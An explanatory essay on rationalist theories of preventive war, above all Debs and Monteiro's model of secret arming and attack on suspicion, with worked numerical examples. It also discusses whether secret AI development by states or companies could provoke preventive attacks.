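# Hidden arming and preventive war, from Iraq in 2003 to secret AI development

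## Why a rival's future power can lead to war

A preventive war is an attack that one side launches to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It can range from an air raid on a single reactor to an invasion. The attacker may have no reason to think that the rival is about to strike, but it fears that a stronger rival could eventually make demands that are hard to refuse. Secrecy makes the decision harder, because a government that cannot see whether its rival is building a weapon may attack on suspicion and be wrong, as the United States was about Iraq in 2003. Political scientists now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI), much of which companies and states develop in secret, could lead to attacks of the same kind.

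Most of the theory on this subject treats war as a failed negotiation. Later models of secret arming build on that theory's simple arithmetic.

### Preventive and pre-emptive war

Levy's *Preventive War* (2011) sums up the reasoning behind preventive war as "better now than later". The declining side still has an advantage but expects to lose it, and would rather fight now than bargain or fight later from a weaker position. By contrast, a side that launches a pre-emptive war expects to be attacked very soon and wants the advantage of striking first, but would prefer no war at all.

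Who fires first does not reliably show whether a war is preventive. German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise because they feared that by 1917 they could no longer beat Russia and France together. Yet they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would take the blame. Their reasoning was still preventive by Levy's definition.

Writers on AI often use "preemptive" for attacks that the older vocabulary calls preventive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to build AI far beyond human ability, calls an attack on an unfinished AI project "preemptive" because it would come before the project is complete. The older term for such an attack is "preventive", since nobody in that scenario expects an imminent attack from the project's owner.

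### The bargain that war throws away

Two states, A and B, have to share a pie worth 1, which might be territory or oil revenue. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the fighting destroys a fifth of it. If the two are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning a pie worth 0.8, so war is worth 0.4 to each of them. Any peaceful split that gives A more than 0.4 and less than 0.6 leaves both better off than war would.

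Powell (2006) uses this set-up in *War as a Commitment Problem*. If A wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of the pie, both sides prefer a peaceful split to war when A's share is between *p*(1 − *d*) and *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. Political scientists call this the bargaining range. Its width is *d*, the fraction that war would destroy. Lopsided odds move the range but don't close it. If A would win nine times out of ten and *d* is 0.2, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92, and B does better to give up most of the pie than to fight.

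Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that the central question in explaining war between leaders who weigh its costs is why they did not reach a deal beforehand. The two sides could have agreed on roughly what the war would have given them and kept the part it would have destroyed. Many familiar explanations do not address this question. No world government stops states from using force, and a leader may expect to gain more from a war than it costs, but neither fact explains why the two sides did not make such a deal.

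Fearon assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the sides disagree about it, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the thing in dispute. The last assumption looks the weakest, because some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon accepted indivisible prizes as a third possible cause of war but doubted that they mattered much, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. Powell went further, arguing that two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw might not hand over the prize.

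### Two reasons why bargaining still fails

Fearon's first main reason is private information, combined with a motive to misrepresent it. If each of the two equal states in the earlier example is certain it would win, each values war at 0.8, and no division of a pie worth 1 can give both of them 0.8. They would discover the mistake if they shared what they know, but neither can trust what the other says, because a state may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength.

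Before the 1904 war between Japan and Russia, Russian leaders were almost sure that they would win, so they refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and Japan had much better intelligence than Russia. Fearon points out that Japan could hardly have shared what it knew. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

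The second main reason is a commitment problem. Both sides may have complete information and know of a deal they both prefer to war, but at least one of them would have a reason to break it later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Expecting to live alongside each other for a long time does not help, because whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate.

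### How a large, rapid shift in power breaks the deal

A rival's growth creates a separate commitment problem. Suppose a new pie arrives every year, and the winner of a war takes all the later pies, but the war makes each one a fifth smaller. Both sides know that A has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 per cent chance from next year on.

If B attacks now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and can expect 0.56 of a pie per year, while A can expect 0.24. Both would do better under many lasting deals, such as one that gives A 0.34 a year and B 0.66. But by next year A could get 0.56 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.34, whatever it had promised. The best offer A can credibly make is the whole pie this year and 0.44 a year afterwards. Compared with attacking, this gives B 0.44 more this year but 0.12 less in every later year. B therefore attacks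 if it values next year's pie at more than about 79 per cent of this year's.

Under Powell's general condition, when the states are patient enough, B prefers war if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the pie that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the pie, B prefers war when A's chance of winning will rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half the pie or more, no rise is large enough, because A's chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 points.

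Speed matters because a slower shift leaves more time for A to compensate B. Suppose that A's chance of winning rises from 30 to 50 per cent next year and to 70 per cent the year after. B can take the whole pie twice before it has to settle for less. A state that values next year's pie at 85 per cent of this year's would attack under the faster shift but keep the peace under this one.

Neither side has misjudged anything in this result, and B attacks with a full understanding of A's strength and motives. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, and does not have to fear that A will attack it one day. His example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Even an Iraq that had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over the price of oil.

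Pre-emptive war is closely related to preventive war. A state that talks when it could have struck first gives the other side the advantage of surprise, and Powell shows that this counts as a sudden shift of power. In the example with a fifth of the pie at stake, talks fail if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its rival does.

Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy is more careful. He knows of no war that the preventive motive was sufficient to cause by itself, and he lists large shifts in power that passed without a preventive war. Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from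 getting nuclear weapons. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, which adds states' uncertain and changing estimates of power to a model of war, finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than earlier models predict. The condition above is best read as describing when the temptation to attack is strong. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", and leaders have other ways to respond to a rising rival, such as finding allies or building up their own forces.

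### Shifts that happen and shifts that states choose

In the example, A grows stronger no matter what anyone does. Some real shifts in power also happen this way, as when one country's economy or population outgrows another's over decades without any single decision causing it.

Other shifts begin when a government chooses to arm, which means making a costly investment in power that takes effect only after a delay. It might start a nuclear programme, buy a large batch of foreign weapons, or build a railway that can carry its army to a distant border, such as the Trans-Siberian railway, which was one of Japan's worries in 1904. Levy notes that such investments tend to raise a state's strength in steps, and that the most important steps cross a threshold, above all the nuclear one. He adds that a strike on such a programme may not be worth the risk if the rival could rebuild within a few years.

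The problem changes when a side can choose whether to arm. Fearon had already seen that a rising state may want to limit its new strength to avoid an attack. Here, the target is the side that may be arming, and the deterrer is the side that must decide whether to attack before the target grows stronger. If the deterrer can see everything the target does, a threat to attack may be enough to prevent arming, because the target would gain nothing from a programme that brings on a war before it is complete. If the target can arm in secret, the threat deters less. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that the deterrer may then attack without conclusive evidence, and may attack a target that was not arming.

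### What a rival has done and what kind of rival it is

In that situation, the deterrer is uncertain about a hidden action, namely whether the target has started a programme. Much of the literature on war deals instead with uncertainty about a rival's type, meaning characteristics that others cannot observe, such as how much it wants to expand or how much pain it will bear in a war.

The difference affects which evidence is useful. A photograph can show that a rival is building a reactor, but not what the rival would do with a bomb. A deterrer may also know its rival's ambitions well and still not know what is happening inside a particular factory.

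In standard models of uncertainty about a rival's type, the type is fixed before the game begins, and the other side tries to learn it. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, for example, a declining state does not know whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. Limited containment makes the rival's friendly gestures more believable, because a hostile rival gains less by faking them. Preventive war then makes sense only if the declining state knows that the rival's goals are incompatible with its own. Hidden arming, by contrast, is a choice the target makes based partly on how likely the deterrer is to catch it and what the deterrer will do if it finds nothing. So the deterrer cannot work out how suspicious to be without also working out how its own monitoring and threats affect the target's choice.

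In practice the two are mixed. A deterrer that sees no programme may still worry about a rival it believes is hostile, but worry much less about one it trusts.

### The counterpart of arming in AI

In AI, the counterpart of arming is investment in capability. The most visible part is buying chips, which supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. With enough compute, a developer can carry out a training run, a long computation that uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists better algorithms and better data alongside compute as drivers of progress, and a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips. A developer can also use its AI to improve AI, for example by having models write code or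 look for better training methods. Researchers call the extreme case, in which each improvement speeds up the next, an intelligence explosion. Like arming, all of these investments take resources now and bring benefits later.

Researchers disagree about whether the payoff from AI could shift power between states as much as Powell's condition requires. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply his argument to the possibility that the United States gets very powerful AI well before anyone else. A US promise today not to use it against other countries would be hard to believe, because the gains from breaking the promise might far exceed any penalty that looks serious now. They also stress that nobody knows whether AI can make a country that dominant.

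Fearon himself doubts that AI would lead to preventive war. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that even a state with far better AI could not reliably disarm a nuclear rival or shield its own cities, so it could not safely invade that rival or push it very far. On this view, war between nuclear powers destroys too much of the pie for a shift in the odds to make it worthwhile. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, replies in effect that attacks depend on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), think such a war is unlikely, and that a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Superintelligence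 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the odds are low because policymakers are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction. It predicts that this would change if one side could see the other's leading AIs going through an intelligence explosion.

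## A model of secret arming and attack on suspicion

Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make, rather than from economic growth.

Such shifts are hard to measure. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns that spending measures what a state puts into its forces, which may differ a lot from the strength it gets. Cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption raise spending without adding strength, and one year's budget leaves out the weapons a country already owns. So a jump in a state's military budget may barely improve its odds of winning a war. But the general claim makes sense, since a government can double its arms budget in a year but not its economy.

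Powell's condition for war takes the shift in power as given, but if most large shifts result from someone's decision, that decision also needs explaining. Debs and Monteiro's model shows when the threat of attack deters a government from arming and when it does not.

### The players and the order of moves

A target and a deterrer divide a pie worth 1, once in each of two periods. The first period has four steps:

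1. The target decides whether to arm. Arming costs something now and makes the target stronger only in the second period.
2. The deterrer gets a signal. If the target is arming, the deterrer sees clear evidence of it with probability *p*. If the target is not arming, the deterrer never sees clear evidence.
3. The deterrer either attacks or offers the target a share of the pie.
4. The target accepts any offer that is at least as good as what it could get by fighting.

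In Powell's formulas *p* was a chance of winning a war, but from here on it is the probability of detection. When the deterrer sees no clear evidence, its signal is ambiguous, because the target may be innocent or may have escaped detection.

If the target armed in the first period and the deterrer left it alone, the target is stronger in the second and the deterrer has to offer it more. If the deterrer attacked, the programme is gone and the target is as weak as before. This war is more limited than the one in Powell's example, where the winner took every later pie, because both sides survive the attack and go back to bargaining.

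Some numbers make this concrete. Suppose that an unarmed target would get 0.2 of the pie out of a war and the deterrer would get 0.7, so that fighting destroys 0.1. An armed target would get 0.7. Arming costs 0.05, and both sides value the second period at 80 per cent of the first. Three quantities, together with *p*, then decide how the game goes:

- *G* is the target's gain from arming, discounted because it comes later. Here it is 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.4.
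- *c* is the cost of a preventive war, meaning the part of the pie that fighting destroys. Here it is 0.1.
- *k* is the cost of arming, here 0.05.

Because the size of the pie is fixed, *G* is also what the deterrer loses if the target arms successfully. The deterrer makes the offers, so it never gives the target more than the target could get by fighting, which is 0.2 while the target is unarmed. The target therefore gets 0.2 in the first period whether there is peace or war. If the deterrer attacks, a target that tried to arm loses only the 0.05 it spent on arming, and an innocent target loses nothing. This is implausible for a real war, and it affects the results.

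### When the threat of attack keeps the peace

If *G* is smaller than *k*, arming is not worth the money and the target does not arm. If *G* is smaller than *c*, the deterrer would rather let the target arm than go to war to stop it. The target can then arm openly, as long as the gain covers the cost of arming, and power shifts peacefully as the deterrer gives it a larger share afterwards. In the example, this would happen if war destroyed half the pie, because *c* would be 0.5 and *G* is 0.4.

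The cases are harder when *G* exceeds both costs, as it does with the numbers above. Suppose first that the deterrer sees everything, so *p* is 1. It will attack any programme, because losing 0.1 to a war is better than losing 0.4 to an armed rival. The target knows that arming would therefore cost it 0.05 and bring it nothing, so it does not arm, and the deterrer has no reason to attack.

In Powell's model, a larger coming shift in power makes war more likely. In Debs and Monteiro's model, when the target chooses the shift and the deterrer can see it, a larger shift makes the threat of attack more credible, and the threat prevents the shift. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) had already shown that, with complete information, shifts in power never lead to war if the states can negotiate over the sources of their power, for example by agreeing on a demilitarised zone. Debs and Monteiro's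 result doesn't require such negotiation.

The political scientist David Lake, replying to them on the blog Duck of Minerva, observed that they had turned a commitment problem into an information problem. That seems partly right. In the model, full transparency secures peace even though the target cannot bind itself to anything. But the commitment problem remains, because if the target could make a binding promise not to arm, the deterrer would have nothing to look for.

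Peace does not require perfect detection. Suppose that the deterrer attacks only when it has clear evidence. A target that arms then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so arming is worth (1 − *p*)*G* on average and costs *k*. The target stays unarmed if

(1 − *p*)*G* ≤ *k*, which is the same as *p* ≥ 1 − *k*/*G*.

With *k* at 0.05 and *G* at 0.4, the threshold is 0.875. If the deterrer would catch at least seven programmes in eight, the target does not start one, so the deterrer has no reason to worry about an ambiguous signal.

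The detection probability needed to deter arming depends only on the ratio of its cost to its gain. If arming cost 0.2, half of its gain, a probability of 0.5 would be enough. If it cost 0.01 with the same gain, the probability would have to be 0.975. Programmes that cost little relative to their gain are therefore the hardest to deter through monitoring.

### Why neither side can be predictable

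Now let *p* be 0.5. If the deterrer attacks only on clear evidence, arming is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the target and costs 0.05, so the target arms. But a deterrer that can work this out knows the target is arming even when it sees no evidence, so it should attack every time. If it always attacks, arming is pointless, so the target doesn't arm, and the deterrer then has no reason to attack.

The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is therefore for each side to choose at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. The target arms with probability *q*, and after an ambiguous signal the deterrer refrains from war with probability *r*.

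Leaders can fit this model without choosing at random. When a leader's two options are about equally good, the choice may depend on small things that the rival cannot see, such as how a cabinet meeting went or what the treasury thought a war would cost that month. The rival can only assign probabilities to the choice, and these are *q* and *r*. Each probability must make the other side's two options equally good, since otherwise the other side would always pick the better one.

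Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, compare this type of problem with inspection games, in which an inspector has to work out whether, say, a factory is obeying pollution rules. The inspector can audit the factory and learn the truth before punishing anyone, but a deterrer has to attack without that knowledge.

The value of *q* comes from the deterrer's side. After an ambiguous signal, the deterrer has to ask how likely it is that the target is arming. The target arms and escapes detection with probability *q*(1 − *p*). An ambiguous signal of any origin has probability 1 − *qp*. So the deterrer's suspicion should be

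*q*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *qp*).

Attacking costs *c* for certain. Waiting costs *G* if the target is arming and nothing if it is not. The deterrer is balanced when its suspicion times *G* equals *c*, or in other words when its suspicion equals *c*/*G*. Solving for *q* gives

*q* = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*G*/*c*).

The value of *r* comes from the target's side. Arming costs *k* and pays *G* only if the deterrer misses the programme and then also decides not to attack on suspicion, which together have probability (1 − *p*)*r*. The target is balanced when (1 − *p*)*rG* equals *k*, so

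*r* = *k* / ((1 − *p*)*G*).

With *p* at 0.5, *q* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.25. In a hundred such confrontations, the target arms in 40. The deterrer catches 20 of these programmes and attacks each time. It finds no clear evidence in the other 80 cases. The target is arming in 20 of those, so the deterrer's suspicion is 25 per cent. It attacks in three-quarters of the 80, which adds 60 wars, 15 against targets that were arming and 45 against targets that were not. In total there are 80 wars, of which 45, or 56 per cent, are mistaken.

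The deterrer in this example attacks knowing there is only a one-in-four chance that the target is arming, because an armed rival would harm it four times as much as a war would. Neither its reasoning nor its intelligence is faulty.

### What better detection changes

The table keeps the same costs and varies the detection probability.

| Detection probability (*p*) | Target arms (*q*) | Deterrer refrains after an ambiguous signal (*r*) | Probability of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
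|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 20% |
| 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 2% |
| 0.875 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 | no wars |

Debs and Monteiro prove in general that better detection lowers both the probability of war and the share of wars that are mistaken. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the mistaken share falls from 56 to 20 per cent, while the probability of war falls only from 0.80 to 0.69.

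Below the threshold, the target arms more often as detection improves, as the second column shows. This follows from Debs and Monteiro's formula for *q*, although their prose suggests that better intelligence makes arming less likely, which is true only above the threshold. A deterrer that catches most programmes is reassured when it sees nothing, so it would stop attacking on suspicion unless targets were arming more often to begin with. At every level of *p* below the threshold, the deterrer is indifferent between attacking and not attacking only if an ambiguous signal leaves it believing there is a 25 per cent chance that the target has armed.

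At any level of detection below the threshold, a target that arms has a one-in-eight chance of avoiding attack. With better detection the deterrer finds more programmes, but it also attacks less often when it finds nothing, and for a target that is arming the two effects cancel out. Only the second effect applies to an innocent target, so its risk of being attacked falls from 75 per cent when *p* is 0.5 to 37.5 per cent when *p* is 0.8.

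In the model, the expected loss from wars and arming together is 0.1 at every value of *p* below the threshold. Each war destroys 0.1 and each programme uses up 0.05. At *p* = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.08 from wars and 0.02 from arming. At *p* = 0.8, it is about 0.07 and 0.03. The two sides fight less as detection improves, but the extra spending on arms cancels the saving. The deterrer bears all of this loss and does exactly as well on average as if it attacked every time. The target does exactly as well as if it never armed. Neither side therefore gains from an improvement in detection that leaves *p* below the threshold. An improvement that carries *p* past the threshold is worth 0.1 to the deterrer.

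Arming and war both drop suddenly at the threshold. Just below it, the target arms about 73 per cent of the time and the probability of war is about 0.64, with almost every war directed at a real programme. Just above it, there is neither arming nor war. The drop is this sharp only if both sides know the exact value of *k*. If the deterrer had only a rough idea of what arming would cost the target, targets with low costs would still arm somewhat above the threshold, and arming and war would fall steeply but not all at once. A government slightly below the threshold could still easily conclude from a long record of caught programmes that its monitoring was failing, when it was close to working.

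Below the threshold, making a programme more expensive, for instance by restricting the sale of parts, leaves the frequency of arming unchanged, because *k* does not appear in the formula for *q*, but makes the deterrer more willing to hold back after an ambiguous signal. The added expense also lowers the threshold, which may matter more.

### Why patience does not secure peace

Real rivals deal with each other for much longer than two periods. In many models, repeated dealings help because each side behaves well today to keep the benefits of cooperation tomorrow, and cooperation is easier the more patient the two sides are. Debs and Monteiro extended their game to an unlimited number of periods to see whether this would preserve peace, and found that it may not.

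In the longer game, a target that arms successfully keeps its new strength permanently. An attack prevents it from arming for *N* periods, and Debs and Monteiro call *N* the effectiveness of a preventive war. *G* is now the total gain from arming over all later periods, and the threshold for detection is still 1 − *k*/*G*. A more patient target puts more weight on later gains, so *G* is larger and the threshold is higher. If the target values the distant future almost as much as the present, *G* is so large that only near-certain detection will deter it.

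The two sides could still try to make a deal in which the deterrer pays the target a bonus each period, on top of what the target could get by fighting, for as long as the deterrer sees no sign of arming. If either side broke the deal, the target would go back to arming with some probability, and the deterrer to attacking with some probability. The bonus has to be large enough that the target prefers it to gambling on secret arming. It also has to be small enough that the deterrer prefers paying it to accepting an occasional war, which would remove the threat for *N* periods without a bonus.

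Let *g* be the target's extra share in each period once it has armed. When both sides are very patient, the smallest bonus that satisfies the target is close to (1 − *p*)*g* per period, and the largest the deterrer will offer is close to *c*/(*N* + 1), the cost of one war spread over the periods it covers. The one-time cost of arming becomes negligible next to gains that continue indefinitely.

If *g* = 0.1, *c* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, and an attack removes the chance to arm for four periods, the target requires a bonus of about 0.05 per period to stay unarmed. The deterrer loses only 0.02 per period from a war when the loss is spread over five periods, so no bonus suits both. If the chance of detection rises to 80 per cent, the bonus the target requires falls to about 0.02, which makes a deal just possible. Better monitoring therefore also helps by reducing the bonus needed to keep the target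 unarmed.

### Why more effective attacks are more often mistaken

If an attack works only for a short time, the deterrer has to expect to repeat it. Let δ be the weight that each side puts on the next period relative to this one. The total cost of attacking now, and again each time the target regains the chance to arm, is

*C* = *c* / (1 − δᴺ⁺¹).

Suppose δ is 0.7 and a war costs 0.1. If each attack removes the chance to arm for only one period, the deterrer would have to fight every second period, and *C* is 0.196. If each attack removes it for ten periods, *C* is 0.102.

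When *C* is larger than *G*, the deterrer gives up on attacking and lets the target arm. This gives a precise form to Levy's remark that a strike may not be worth the risk if the rival can soon rebuild. When *C* is smaller than *G*, detection is below the threshold and no deal is within reach, the two sides go back to choosing by odds. The formula for *r* does not change. The formula for *q* becomes

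*q* = 1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)(*G*/*C* − 1)/(1 − δ)).

When *G* is 0.4, *k* is 0.05 and *p* is 0.5, the two kinds of attack have the following results in any period when the target has the chance to arm.

| How long an attack works (*N*) | Target arms | Deterrer's suspicion after an ambiguous signal | Probability of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.37 | 22% | 0.80 | 60% |
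| 10 periods | 0.17 | 9% | 0.77 | 81% |

The longer-lasting attack makes war slightly less likely, but a war that does occur is much more likely to be a mistake. When the effect of an attack lasts ten periods, the deterrer is willing to attack on less suspicion, so in equilibrium the target arms less often. The deterrer then finds fewer real programmes to attack, but it still attacks as often as before after an ambiguous signal, and more of those attacks hit targets that have not armed.

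But more effective attacks also make war possible in more situations. If a war cost 0.22 in this example, a deterrer whose attacks worked for only one period would let the target arm, while one whose attacks worked for ten would go to war. On Duck of Minerva, Lake summarised the model as predicting that cheaper and more effective wars raise the chance of preventive war. That is right about whether war is possible, but once it is possible, making it cheaper or more effective lowers its probability a little and raises the share of mistakes. Cheap sabotage, which states might use against each other's AI projects, would lower *c* and so have the same effects, though *N* would also be low if the rival could repair the damage in weeks.

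### The assumptions that carry the result

Lake calls the delay between arming and its benefits the key innovation in the model. If new weapons worked at once, the target would already be stronger by the time the deterrer could react, leaving no window for a preventive war. The length of the delay also matters in practice, because a longer delay gives the deterrer more chances to check for arming. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a nuclear programme that advances by chance and a rival that observes it imperfectly. The rival waits until a bomb seems imminent before attacking.

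The model also assumes that an attack always destroys the programme, and its results depend heavily on this. Suppose that attacks in the two-period example worked only half the time. Arming would still cost the target only 0.05, but it would be worth at least 0.2 even if the deterrer always attacked, so the target would always arm. The deterrer would always attack, since half of 0.4 is more than 0.1. There would be more wars than before, but none would be mistaken. With these numbers, mistaken wars occur only if an attack works more than 87.5 per cent of the time, because only then can the fear of an attack keep some targets from arming. The model's warning about attacks on innocent targets therefore applies mainly to deterrers that are very good at attacking.

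The model also assumes that clear evidence of arming is never wrong, which rules out forged documents and misread photographs. Every mistaken war in it therefore comes from a deterrer that attacked without conclusive evidence. Jelnov and colleagues instead let the deterrer's intelligence either miss real arming or report arming that isn't happening. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019), in *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption*, do the same and also let the target jam the signal.

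The model also assumes that a target loses nothing in an attack except its investment. If it lost another 0.2, half of what a successful programme would bring, a detection probability of about 58 per cent would be enough to deter arming, compared with 87.5 per cent in the original example. Since real wars are usually terrible for the weaker side, the model probably overstates how good detection has to be. An innocent target in the model also has no reason to mind being attacked, so the model cannot explain why such a target would fail to prove its innocence.

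In the model, only the target can arm. The deterrer's strength is fixed, so it cannot respond to a suspected programme by building up its own forces, and the target has no reason to worry about what the deterrer may be building in secret. In an arms race, each side would be both target and deterrer.

The model also assumes that both sides know all the numbers, including the odds of detection. Biran and colleagues relax this assumption as well, by letting only the deterrer know how good its intelligence is. Lake objects that the model makes the deterrer unsure whether the target is arming, and argues that American officials in 2003 were convinced that Iraq was.

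Finally, the detection probability is fixed in this model. In practice, both sides have some control over how much the deterrer sees. The target can bury its laboratories or open them to inspectors, and the deterrer can spend more on satellites and spies.

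## Models in which secrecy is chosen or transparency does harm

In Debs and Monteiro's model, good enough detection brings peace. In some models with different assumptions, states prefer secrecy even though it can lead to war. In others, a clearer view of the rival makes an attack or an accident more likely.

### Why states keep each other guessing

Fearon treated private information as something states already have when they start to bargain. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show that states can create it themselves. In their setup, two states begin with no secrets, invest in their forces, and then bargain. If they fail to agree, they fight a war whose outcome depends on both investments. Across a large class of such models, each state has a reason to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

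*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two states that cannot see what arms the other has bought. If both were expected to arm to levels that guaranteed peace, either could secretly skip the purchase, keep the money and still have peace. Those levels therefore cannot last. Each state has to arm unpredictably, and sometimes one demands too much from a rival that turns out to be strong.

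Meirowitz and Sartori use this to explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and often disagree about who is stronger. Lindsey (2018), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, adds that an enemy who knows little about a state's forces may choose the wrong way to fight them. Both strong and weak states may therefore gain more from hiding their forces than from revealing them in negotiations.

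### Hidden arming when the weapons already work

*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models a simpler case in which only one side can arm. The target secretly decides whether to arm, and the deterrer then makes it an offer. The weapons work immediately, so there is no time for a preventive war. War starts only if the target rejects the offer.

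Suppose an armed target would get 0.3 of the pie from a war and an unarmed one 0.1. Arming costs 0.05, and a war against an armed target destroys 0.2. The deterrer can offer 0.3, which any target accepts, or 0.1, which only an unarmed target accepts. If the deterrer were sure the target had armed, it would offer 0.3, but then the target could save 0.05 by not arming and still get 0.3. If the deterrer were sure the target had not armed, it would offer 0.1, but then the target would do better to arm and fight, so both sides have to be unpredictable.

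Let *G* be the difference that arming makes to the target's result in a war (0.2), *c* the share of the pie that a war against an armed target destroys (0.2), and *k* the cost of arming (0.05). Then:

- the target arms with probability *G*/(*c* + *G*), which is 0.5;
- the deterrer makes the low offer with probability *k*/*G*, which is 0.25;
- war breaks out with probability *k*/(*c* + *G*), which is 0.125.

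In all of these wars, the target has actually armed. Hidden arming is therefore enough to cause war, but a mistaken preventive war can happen only if the deterrer also has a chance to attack before the weapons work.

In Meirowitz and colleagues' model, if an embargo raises the cost of arming from 0.05 to 0.15, the target arms just as often, but the chance of war triples to 37.5 per cent. Arming and war both stop only when the cost passes 0.2. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a higher cost instead makes the deterrer attack less often on suspicion. In both models, the deterrer's behaviour has to keep arming just worthwhile, so when the cost rises, the deterrer has to make arming more attractive relative to staying unarmed. Attacking less often does this in Debs and Monteiro's model. In Meirowitz and colleagues' model, however, an armed target can always get 0.3, by agreement or by fighting, so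 the deterrer can only do it by making the low offer more often, which leaves unarmed targets worse off.

Humanitarian aid can also make war more likely. If both sides expect aid to offset half the damage from a war against an armed target, the target arms about 70 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the chance of war rises from 12.5 to about 15 per cent. Help that is useful only to a well-armed target, such as advanced military training, makes war less likely. If it raises what an armed target can get from a war to 0.4, the chance of war falls to 10 per cent, because the deterrer is less willing to gamble on a low offer. In all these cases the expected loss from arming and war together equals the cost of arming. These predictions come from a very simple game, but Meirowitz and colleagues get the same results when the target can choose how much to arm and its costs and gains rise in proportion.

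### What inspections do in this game

Suppose an inspector reveals the target's choice to the deterrer with probability *z* before the deterrer makes its offer. A target that the inspector finds unarmed gets only 0.1, so staying unarmed becomes less attractive. To balance this, the deterrer has to be generous more often when the inspector learns nothing. The chance of war falls to (*k* − *zG*)/(*c* + *G*), which is 7.5 per cent when *z* is 0.1 and zero when *z* is 0.25. For *z* up to 0.25, the target arms as often as before and does no better or worse, and the deterrer gets the whole benefit of the inspections.

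Meirowitz and colleagues give the same arming rate for higher values of *z*, but this does not follow from the payoffs in their model. Once *z* is above 0.25, the inspector exposes unarmed targets so often that the target always does better by arming, and so it always arms. The deterrer then always gives it 0.3. There is no war, but the deterrer is no better off than it was without inspections.

Near-perfect detection stops arming in Debs and Monteiro's model but guarantees it in this one. In theirs, the deterrer discovers an unfinished programme and can destroy it, whereas here it discovers working weapons and has to make concessions to keep the peace. Inspections therefore discourage arming only if they find a programme early enough for the deterrer to destroy it.

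### States that do not know their own strength

A state may also have to find out how strong it is. In *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), one state can pay to learn privately how well it would do in a war, for instance through secret exercises or weapons tests. The other state then makes a final offer without knowing whether its rival has learned anything.

Suppose that war is worth either 0.2 or 0.4 to the first state, with equal odds. If the state doesn't know which, the least it will accept is 0.3, so a rival that drives a hard bargain will offer that. Learning the true value is worth most at this offer. Half the time the state would discover that it could get 0.4 by fighting, which is 0.1 more than the offer, so the information is worth 0.05 on average. At a more generous offer of 0.36, it would be worth only 0.02. Hard bargaining gives the first state a reason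 to acquire the private information that can then lead to war.

The risk of war is highest when a state needs a moderate amount of resources to learn its own strength. If it needs too many, nobody learns and the two sides agree. If it needs few, the state always learns, and its rival takes this into account. In between, the rival has to guess whether the state has learned. It may make a low offer meant for a state that has discovered it is weak, and a state that has learned nothing will reject it. Some of these wars would not have happened if the state had known more about its own strength. In models of secret arming, by contrast, a state always knows its own strength, so private information cannot help it to accept a poor offer.

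### War between states that can see each other's forces

In Jackson and Morelli's model, two countries choose their arms at the same time, and each sees the other's forces before deciding whether to attack. In the basic version, they cannot negotiate. The winner takes over the loser's country and gains part of its future output.

If war is very costly, neither side ever attacks. If it costs very little, even countries of equal strength fight, to avoid paying for future arms. In the middle range, war is certain eventually, though peace may last a long time first. If both countries armed equally and stayed at peace, either could spend slightly less without making itself worth attacking. So, apart from special cases, no fixed level of arms is stable, and each country has to vary its choice.

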